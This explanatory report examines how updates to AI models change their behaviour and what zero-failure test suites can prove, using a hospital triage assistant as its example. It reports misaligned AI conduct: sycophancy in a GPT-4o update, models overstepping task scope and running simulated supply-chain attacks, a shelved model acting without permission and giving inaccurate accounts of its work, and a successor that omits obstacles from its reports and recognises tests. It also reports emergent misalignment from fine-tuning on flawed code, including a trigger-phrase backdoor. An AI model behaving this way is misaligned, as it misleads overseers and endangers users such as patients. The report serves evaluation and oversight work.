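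In an addendum to Opus 4's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, meaning its capabilities differed too little from Opus 4's to require a full assessment. Anthropic ran a smaller set of tests anyway. Opus 4.1 responded harmfully to about 1.2% of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 2.7% for Opus 4. An equally large increase in harmful responses wouldn't have met either condition.

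One advantage of the six-month condition was that a series of small updates couldn't postpone the next full assessment indefinitely, because Anthropic counted the six months from the last one.

Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, relies more on periodic reports. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they could cause harm and what protections are in place. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also publish an analysis of how that model affects the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly more capable, and it can leave smaller updates until the next report. Opus releases in 2026 have averaged 57 days apart, so one to three new versions could appear between reports. The news site Semafor reported that Version 3 also dropped an earlier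 pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. This last condition is useful because it can apply even when the model's weights have not changed. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

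The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. As at the other two companies, the developer decides what is meaningful or material, and an update below the threshold goes through only the developer's ordinary release tests.

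### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator embedded in a company could question these classifications before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

It isn't clear how much progress either company has made since. The value of the arrangement will depend on details that a pledge can leave open. Evaluators who see only the models the company has marked for full evaluation can't catch a release it wrongly classified as minor. They would need access to every planned release and enough time to run their own tests. They would also need a way to make disagreements public, because a company eager to release a model could otherwise overrule them without its customers knowing.

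### A small update that changes conduct

Suppose the supplier of the triage assistant's model trains it further to make it more agreeable. The extra training uses 0.1% of the original computation, and the model's scores on standard capability tests rise by less than a point. But the new version is more likely to accept patients' explanations of their symptoms. When a patient says his chest pain is only indigestion, it is less likely to ask whether his arm hurts too, which can be a sign of a heart attack.

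Each year, 20,000 of the hospital's million conversations describe an emergency. The old version would miss 40 of them and the new one would miss 60. Over the seven weeks before the next replacement, the new version would miss about eight emergencies instead of five, a difference nobody would notice from the logs.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, finished system | Whether the vendor planned the change, and whether it affects compliance | A new assessment is possible, but only if the vendor discovers the loss of accuracy |
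| EU AI Act, model | Who made the change, and how much computation it took | Still the same model, because the supplier made the change |
| EU code of practice | Whether the change undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable | Probably no immediate update of the report |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own definition of "substantially modified" | Probably no new transparency report |
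| Anthropic's policy | Whether the model is significantly more capable | Wait for the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's framework | An unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a significant change in deployment | No new evaluation |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No new assessment |

Only the EU's rule for finished systems is likely to apply, and only after the vendor finds the problem. The case is plausible, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model's answers too agreeable.

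### Should capability and compute be the triggers?

The case for these triggers is mainly practical. A supplier has to plan how much computation it will use before training starts, so it can estimate the figure early, and a regulator can check it later against hardware records. Capability tests are largely automatic, so the developer can reserve weeks of expert time for the few models most likely to have acquired a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. For that kind of risk, a small gain in capability is fairly good evidence that the danger hasn't grown much.

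A trigger based on any change in a model's behavior would have the opposite problem, because almost every update changes some answers and would therefore need a full evaluation. A supplier that wanted to correct a dangerous answer about medicines might have to leave the old version in use for weeks while it tested the new one for weapons and hacking risks.

But a model's behavior can change greatly with very little computation. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it is a worse one for how a model behaves toward a patient. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, show that models can differ greatly even when the computation is the same. They fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 combinations of model and data amount 59 times, for 2,124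 runs, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples.

With one model trained on 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 0.97 for balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. About one run in five fell below the researchers' pass mark, and several were close to guessing. A failed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as finding no false answers. The tests used small and medium-sized models on a single task, so the one-in-five figure doesn't apply to the supplier's model. A supplier would also surely notice if a flagship model was only guessing, but it could more easily miss a modest decline in one kind of conversation.

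The result also matters for changes planned in advance. Suppose a vendor's plan allows it to retrain a small emergency detector four times a year by a fixed method, and one run in five fails. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The vendor would therefore need to test every model the method produces, even if the method itself had been approved.

A rule that separates quick tests from full evaluations would resolve much of the disagreement. A developer could run a short set of conduct tests on every version and keep the full evaluation for versions that are more capable or do noticeably worse on the short set. It would compare each version with the last one it fully evaluated, as the FDA compares a changed device with the last one it cleared. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing its conduct, which suggests that developers can already act on such results,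 but a written rule would make the results harder to ignore when a release is urgent.

A supplier with customers in every industry is unlikely to have a short test set that includes patients who mistake a heart attack for indigestion. The triage vendor would have to test for such cases itself, even when the supplier describes the update as minor.

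## How a model's behaviour changes between versions

Suppliers often know what they wanted an update to change, but not what else it changed. People have found some of these side effects by asking two versions the same questions. Others became public when a developer withdrew or shelved a model and explained why.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered to developers. In one test, they asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

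Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics from a test that asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version carried out the divisions it claimed to be doing. On this evidence, the update changed which answer GPT-4 guessed, and the March version had not been able to identify primes either.

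Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in the long and expensive pre-training run, from its behaviour, which depends heavily on cheaper fine-tuning afterwards. Suppliers repeat the fine-tuning regularly, so behaviour can change a lot while capabilities stay much the same.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. Both results could be right if the mixed set included easier composites. The March version may have recognised that a number such as 4,000 isn't prime but only guessed at one such as 17,947, which is 131 × 137.

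This dispute undermines the assumption that passing a test again is as informative as passing it the first time. Every prompt in the hospital's adversarial suite describes an emergency, just as every number in the original test was prime. A model could therefore get a perfect score by raising the alarm every time. The vendor could catch this by pairing each prompt with a similar one that describes something harmless, such as real indigestion.

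Other results from the same comparison don't depend on a habit of guessing. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for the code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The June version wrote better programs, but it would have broken any product that ran its output without first removing the formatting.

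The triage assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the vendor's software alerts a nurse whenever the model's reply begins with the word EMERGENCY. If a new version puts the word in bold by adding asterisks, the software no longer finds a match and no nurse gets the alert, even though the model classified the case correctly and the alert code hasn't changed. An engineer tracing the effects of "better formatting" would have little reason to check the alert code.

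Testing instructions one at a time can also miss a change. GPT-4's accuracy on three simple formatting instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, changed by at most four percentage points between March and June. When Chen and colleagues combined two of the instructions, accuracy fell over the same period by 24% for one pair and 9.2% for another. A vendor's system instructions may contain dozens of rules the model must follow at once.

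On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between two versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A correct answer from the old version was therefore weaker evidence that the new version would answer the same question correctly than the two averages suggest.

Some of the changes were improvements. The researchers asked 100 questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly, and GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's rules, it fell from 78% to 31%. But the refusals also became shorter, often a bare apology where the March version had given a paragraph of reasons. If a patient asked the triage assistant how many of her tablets would be fatal, a one-line refusal might pass the supplier's safety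 test. But it would be a critical failure if she had already taken them and the assistant didn't send her to emergency care.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's review.

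The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals rate the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

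OpenAI's standard tests of the finished model, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

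The A/B test was weak evidence because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, then tested whether users approved. Users may approve of a harmful answer because they rate it before the harm occurs. For example, a patient with early signs of a heart attack may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that says his chest pain is only indigestion.

The case weakens the assumption that engineers can predict a change's effects. OpenAI had examined the parts of the update separately but didn't foresee their combined effect. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

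### GPT-6.1 Astra and its neighbours

In September 2026, OpenAI had tests for the relevant fault and shelved a model. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month with evidence that the model stayed within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test based on the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

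Less than four weeks later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Public reports don't name the evaluations or give the scores, so outsiders can't judge the size of the decline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in testing, OpenAI's staff saw the model sometimes carry on without asking permission, use external tools unsafely, and give inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

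It had also improved by becoming less "lazy" when a task became hard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off". The two changes may well be connected, since a model that gives up less easily at an obstacle may also be less likely to stop at a limit. The same persistence could lead the triage assistant to keep questioning a patient when it should hand the conversation to a nurse.

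GPT-6 Astra's good results on staying in scope evidently didn't carry over to its successor. Two tests can also give opposite results for the same pair of versions. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. OpenAI's scope test alone would have led a customer to expect the opposite. The Next Web gives the attack rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

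OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks in early tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal limits in response and was still investigating the omissions.

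The model also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a pass from the new version is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use than the same pass from the old one. The vendor's stored prompts, each written to provoke a failure, may look more like tests than a real patient's rambling message does.

Updates can also improve conduct. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to induce errors, its error rate at the lowest-effort setting fell from 53.6% to 16.7%. The shelved Astra, also a "6.1" model, did worse than its predecessor on scope and honesty, so a customer could not have inferred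 from the version number whether conduct had improved.

### Training on flawed code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no medical or moral advice.

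The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. When a user complained of boredom, one answer suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for old pills to take.

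Two comparison models help explain the result. One was trained on secure code and showed no such change. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model gave almost no harmful answers. The flaws alone therefore can't account for the change, which seems to depend on the assistant slipping flaws into code for users who hadn't asked for them.

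A change impact analysis that starts from the intended change can't find an effect like this. The analyst would record that the model now produces this kind of code and rerun the programming tests. Nothing in that process would lead them to test what the model says to a bored user about a medicine cabinet. The harmful and harmless datasets contained the same code, so even an expert who read every line of it couldn't have told them apart.

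The team also trained models to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Those models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost never without it. Tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

There are good reasons not to apply these rates to ordinary updates. Suppliers don't deliberately train their models on sabotaged code, and they mix in many kinds of data, including examples of safe conduct, which probably suppress the effect. The researchers also chose the eight questions that produced the 20% rate partly because they drew striking answers. But the experiment does show that narrow training does not guarantee a narrow effect on the model's behaviour. The triage vendor would be assuming that it does if it fine-tuned the assistant to write better appointment letters and then retested only the letters.

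### Fading medical disclaimers

Behaviour can also change gradually over several generations of models. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked language models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions. They counted how often the answers included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the system isn't qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor didn't count on its own. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For interpretations of medical images, such as chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

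If one product's score on the written questions had fallen by the same amount over 20 equal updates, each update would have lowered it by only about 1.3 percentage points. Comparing each version with a fixed starting point, as in Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, would be more likely to reveal the decline.

The study compares models from several companies, so part of the decline may reflect which models were available each year. The loss of disclaimers may also matter less than it sounds, because newer models are generally more accurate and people learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer. But an old usability study could still mislead the hospital. If patients in 2023 saw frequent disclaimers and rang a nurse when in doubt, patients who see none may not do the same. The vendor can solve this particular problem with a fixed notice in the chat window that stays in place when the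 model changes.

### Finding the cause of a change

When the triage assistant starts handling some conversations worse, the cause could be new weights, new instructions or filters, or an unannounced change by the supplier. It could also be chance, which the vendor should rule out first.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by running a survey of opinion questions twice on each of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than this randomness would explain. Because the disagreement between runs more than doubled from March to June, a vendor needs to measure it again for each version.

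A vendor that runs each version only once can easily mistake luck for a regression, which is a failure by the new version on a case that the old one handled correctly. Suppose that, out of a thousand test prompts, both versions fail 10% of the time on the same 20 and never fail on the rest. For each of those 20 prompts, the chance that the old version passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The vendor would therefore see an average of 1.8 apparent regressions, and as many apparent improvements, although the two versions are equally good. Repeating each prompt many times shows how often each version fails on it.

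The same baseline makes nightly tests better at exposing silent changes if the vendor keeps its own instructions and settings fixed. The vendor also needs to compare the answers as well as the scores, because a score can stay the same even when the model makes different mistakes. If about 15 of 500 answers normally differ from one night to the next, the number will rarely exceed 25 by chance. A night with 50 differences would mean that something had changed on the supplier's side, but the test would not identify what had changed.

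During the GPT-4o episode, ChatGPT users went through four configurations in less than a week, all named GPT-4o. They started with the old version and then received the update. OpenAI changed the model's system instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Even when outsiders can see that a service has changed, they often can't tell which part changed. Chen and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had probably added a stronger "safety layer" to GPT-4 by June 2023, but they couldn't look inside the service to check. A vendor can check the effect of its own filters by recording every message they block and rerunning the tests with the filters off, but it usually has to ask the supplier about the supplier's filters.

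The effects of new instructions and new weights are harder to separate because each changes the effect of the other. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". GPT-6 Astra tended towards long, heavily formatted answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra is brief by default. An instruction that cut the old model's answers to a sensible length could make the new model leave out something a patient needs to know.

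To separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the instructions, the vendor can test each set of weights with each set of instructions. In the invented results below, the vendor ran 500 conversations about chest discomfort for each combination and recorded how often the assistant asked whether the pain had spread to the arm or jaw.

| | Old instructions, with "be concise" | New instructions, without it |
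|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 94% | 93% |
| New weights | 81% | 94% |

The 13-point fall is unlikely to be chance, though differences of one point could easily be. The new weights do badly only with the old instructions, so the vendor can fix the problem by deleting the "be concise" line. If it had changed the weights and the instructions together, it would have measured 94% before and after, and would not have learned that the new model depends on the wording. Someone could then have put the line back a month later, thinking it harmless.

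If both figures for the new weights had been low, the weights would be the likely cause. The vendor could then try other instructions, wait for the next version or stay on the old one. A new version can also behave in ways that no existing instruction covers. According to Search Engine Journal, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It would be a critical failure if a triage assistant offered to alert a nurse and the patient closed the window or passed out before answering.

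The vendor can fill in the top row of the table only while the supplier still offers the old model. If nobody notices a fault until after the supplier has retired that model, the vendor can compare the new model's answers with the old ones it stored, but it can't ask the old model new questions.

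## What zero critical failures on a fixed test suite proves

When a new version of the triage assistant gets through all 1,000 prompts in the adversarial suite without a critical failure, the vendor has direct evidence that the failures it already knew about haven't come back, because the prompts reproduce them. The result is much weaker evidence that the assistant will rarely fail with real patients. To show that, the vendor would need many independent tests drawn from real conversations.

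### How low a failure rate 1,000 clean trials can show

In the most favourable case, the vendor would pick its 1,000 tests at random from the conversations patients really have, and the result of one test would not depend on the result of another. If a version fails critically in a share p of conversations, the chance that it handles one correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

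(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%. A version with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trials without a critical failure, so the vendor can reasonably rule out a rate that high. A rate just below 0.3% remains possible, and would mean about 3,000 critical failures a year in the hospital's 1,000,000 conversations.

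This is only an upper limit. A version that failed just 40 times a year would also very likely produce a clean run. To show a rate below one in a million, or about one critical failure a year, the vendor would need about 3 million clean trials. The hospital takes three years to have that many conversations, and the supplier would replace the model about 22 times in that time.

The vendor can get a tighter limit from the same number of tests by sampling only conversations that describe an emergency, since only those can end in a critical failure. About 20,000 of the million conversations describe emergencies, so a random thousand would include about 20 of them. If the vendor drew all 1,000 tests at random from the emergencies and found no critical failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3% of emergencies, or 60 critical failures a year instead of 3,000. The vendor couldn't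 use the assistant's own alerts to find these conversations, because the sample would then leave out every emergency that the assistant had missed.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the vendor wrote 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and a model that handles one wording always handles the other 19, the vendor has 50 independent results, not 1,000, and the limit rises to about 6%.

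### Hard prompts are not a sample of real conversations

The vendor wrote its prompts to provoke failures, so they aren't a random sample. A defender of the suite could argue that this makes a clean run more impressive, since an assistant that handles a thousand hard cases should handle ordinary ones easily.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states this argument mathematically. A test is informative if unsafe models tend to fail it and acceptable ones tend to pass. In one example, an attack has a 90% chance of drawing a harmful answer from an unsafe model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. One failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts, which would draw a harmful answer from an unsafe model once in 1,000 times.

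Nobody knows those percentages for the triage suite. Its prompts are hard only in ways the vendor thought of. A frightened patient who describes a stroke in a mixture of two languages may confuse the model more than any stored prompt does, without trying to.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and test results predict its reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The failure rate on an adversarial suite could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among patients, so the vendor can't quote 0.3% as an upper limit on the failure rate in the hospital.

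### Running the same prompt many times

Even showing that known failures haven't come back takes more than one run of each prompt, because the model's output is partly random. If a version fails a prompt 10% of the time, a single run will miss the fault nine times out of ten. The vendor would need 29 clean runs to rule out a 10% failure rate on that prompt with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a 1% rate.

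Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested small language models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety test, running each prompt 5 times and then, in a separate test, 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both tests, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer was 771 with 5 runs and 1,554 with 150. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe answers, but missed many of the prompts that could produce one.

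They also tested a more efficient way to use extra runs. They ranked the apparently safe prompts by their predicted likelihood of failing later, based on the prompts' wording and the results of the first five runs. For Qwen, the top tenth of that ranking contained about a quarter of the hidden failures. The triage vendor could do something similar by repeating the prompts that most resemble earlier failures.

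Repeated runs are still needed at temperature zero, the least random setting. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% for a small Gemma model at that setting. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found no failures at temperature zero on a large majority of prompts for several models, but with only three runs per prompt. It cautions that such a result doesn't measure reliability under sustained use.

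Repeats can't replace new prompts, however. Suppose the assistant always fails in 0.1% of the situations patients describe and never fails in the rest. If the vendor tests 1,000 randomly chosen situations ten times each, it gets 10,000 results but still has a 37% chance of missing the problem, the same as if it had tested each situation once. With 10,000 different situations, that chance falls to about 0.005%.

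Repeating a prompt would be as useful as testing a new one only if every prompt were equally likely to cause a failure. In Broadwater and Broadwater's test, 4,140 of the 5,694 prompts produced no unsafe answer from Qwen in 150 runs, so the risk was far from equal across prompts.

### How often a bad version passes

The chance that a version passes the gate is also (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes a perfect grader and independent prompts, each with the failure rate shown on the left.

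| Failure rate | Passes 100 prompts | Passes 1,000 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a version failed critically in one of every 1,000 real conversations, the hospital would have about 1,000 critical failures a year. Yet a version with that failure rate on the suite has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts on the first attempt. If the vendor is allowed three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.37)³, or about 75%.

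This can happen without anyone cheating, for example when the first run fails, an engineer suspects a fault in the test equipment, and someone starts the run again. To keep this version's chance of passing at 5%, the vendor would need about 3,000 prompts if it allows one attempt and about 4,100 if it allows three.

A vendor can also pass on the second attempt by fixing only the assistant's response to the prompt it failed. For example, the vendor might add a line about heartburn and jaw pain to the system instructions, and the assistant would then have no critical failures on the suite. Its failure rate in situations the suite doesn't cover may hardly have changed.

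The table also shows why a vendor might prefer a small suite. A version that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-prompt suite, but only a 37% chance of passing a 10,000-prompt suite. A version that fails ten times as often has the same 37% chance of passing the smaller suite. A rule that demands zero failures without setting a minimum suite size therefore penalises vendors that test more thoroughly.

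*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) follows a marketing assistant through 38 test runs in four weeks. The release gate required the assistant to pass 95% of the safety tests. Only two runs scored 100% on safety, and both used the smallest suite, which had 13 tests in total. If every failed safety test had counted as critical, a gate that allowed no critical failures would have blocked the other 36 runs.

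A clean run on a few hundred prompts can still be good evidence against frequent failures, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. Kaur considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%, a clean run on that many prompts cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 43%.

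### Mistakes by the grader

A person or program has to decide whether each output is a critical failure. If an automated grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs, a version that never fails will still get ten false failures on average in 10,000 outputs. Its chance of getting none is about one in 22,000, so it would almost never pass a test that requires zero failures. With 1,000 outputs it would pass 37% of the time, the same as a perfectly graded version with a true failure rate of one in 1,000.

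A vendor in this position would be tempted to make the grader more lenient, but the grader would then miss more real failures. If it detects only a share s of them, the limit after n clean trials becomes about 3/(n × s). Broadwater and Broadwater checked their automated grader against 200 responses that one of them scored without seeing its labels. The grader caught 76% of the failures the human identified, and the human disagreed with about 19% of the failures it reported. If the triage vendor's grader caught 76% of critical failures, the limit for 1,000 clean trials would rise from 0.3% to 0.39%, or about 3,900 critical failures a year.

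This correction assumes that the grader misses all kinds of failure equally often. A language model used as a grader may share the weaknesses of the model it grades. If both accept a patient's claim that his chest pain is indigestion, the grader will pass the answers it should fail, and a longer test won't reveal the problem.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. In Maiorano's study, two people independently judged 60 of the marketing assistant's answers and agreed on 50. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.36. Kappa between a language model and the automated release gate was 0.13.

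The language model disagreed with the gate on 22 answers. The gate had rejected 13 of them for being too slow or for taking the wrong route through the software, neither of which the language model could see in the text. The language model rejected the other nine for faults the gate had missed, such as invented product features. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the language model was a poor grader. The disagreement between the two people is more worrying for a zero-failure gate, because a version could pass or fail depending on who read its answers.

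### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation sets the most extreme reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers could expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

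Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system received one input a month in service and engineers could test one every tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. The triage assistant is somewhat similar, because a computer can simulate thousands of conversations at once, while a conversation with a real patient takes several minutes.

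But somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct, as Butler and Finelli noted. If a clinician needed two minutes per conversation, grading 3 million of them would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 working years. An automated grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 conversations, which a clinician could check in 100 hours. The vendor would then depend on the grader to catch real failures.

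Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their 1993 paper. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs mattered more. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can afford.

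According to their 1993 paper, a program that has worked without failure for some period has only an even chance of doing so for another period of the same length, if nobody has other grounds for confidence in it. The hospital has 1,000 conversations in about nine hours. Even if the vendor's thousand tests had been typical of those conversations, there would be an even chance of a critical failure in that time after release.

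Someone with good prior reasons to trust the program can justifiably be more confident. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours only if the engineer believed this before the test, so the test adds almost nothing. For the triage assistant, the obvious source of prior confidence is experience with the old version, if enough of that experience carries over to the new one.

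A safer solution is to design the service so that it doesn't need a nearly perfect program. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance from the British nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, it had to add a separate safety mechanism. The hospital could have a nurse review every conversation that ends with advice to stay at home. If the assistant missed one emergency in 1,000 and the nurse caught nine in ten of those, together they would miss one in 10,000. The nurse may catch fewer than that, because a description that misleads the model may also mislead a person.

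### What factories learned from zero-acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have argued about zero-failure rules for decades. A customer that buys bolts in large lots can't inspect every bolt, so it inspects a sample and decides whether to accept the lot based on the sample. Under a zero-acceptance plan, the customer doesn't accept the lot if even one bolt in the sample is defective.

The US Department of Defense adopted this policy in 1986 and set out sampling plans in a 1996 standard, MIL-STD-1916. ASTM, a standards organisation, still publishes the plans in a guide. Carmen Liuzza and Geza Pap, two quality specialists at a US Army arsenal, defended the policy in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*. They argue that if a customer accepts one defect in a sample of 100, the supplier will conclude that a 1% defect rate is good enough. The department wanted a defect rate between one and 100 per million,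 and wanted suppliers to act on every defect they found.

Liuzza and Pap describe samples as fairly weak evidence compared with good control of the production process, and they don't claim that a sample without defects proves the whole lot has none. When a lot fails, the department withholds acceptance while the two sides discuss whether to reject the lot, sort it, rework it, or accept it in return for a concession.

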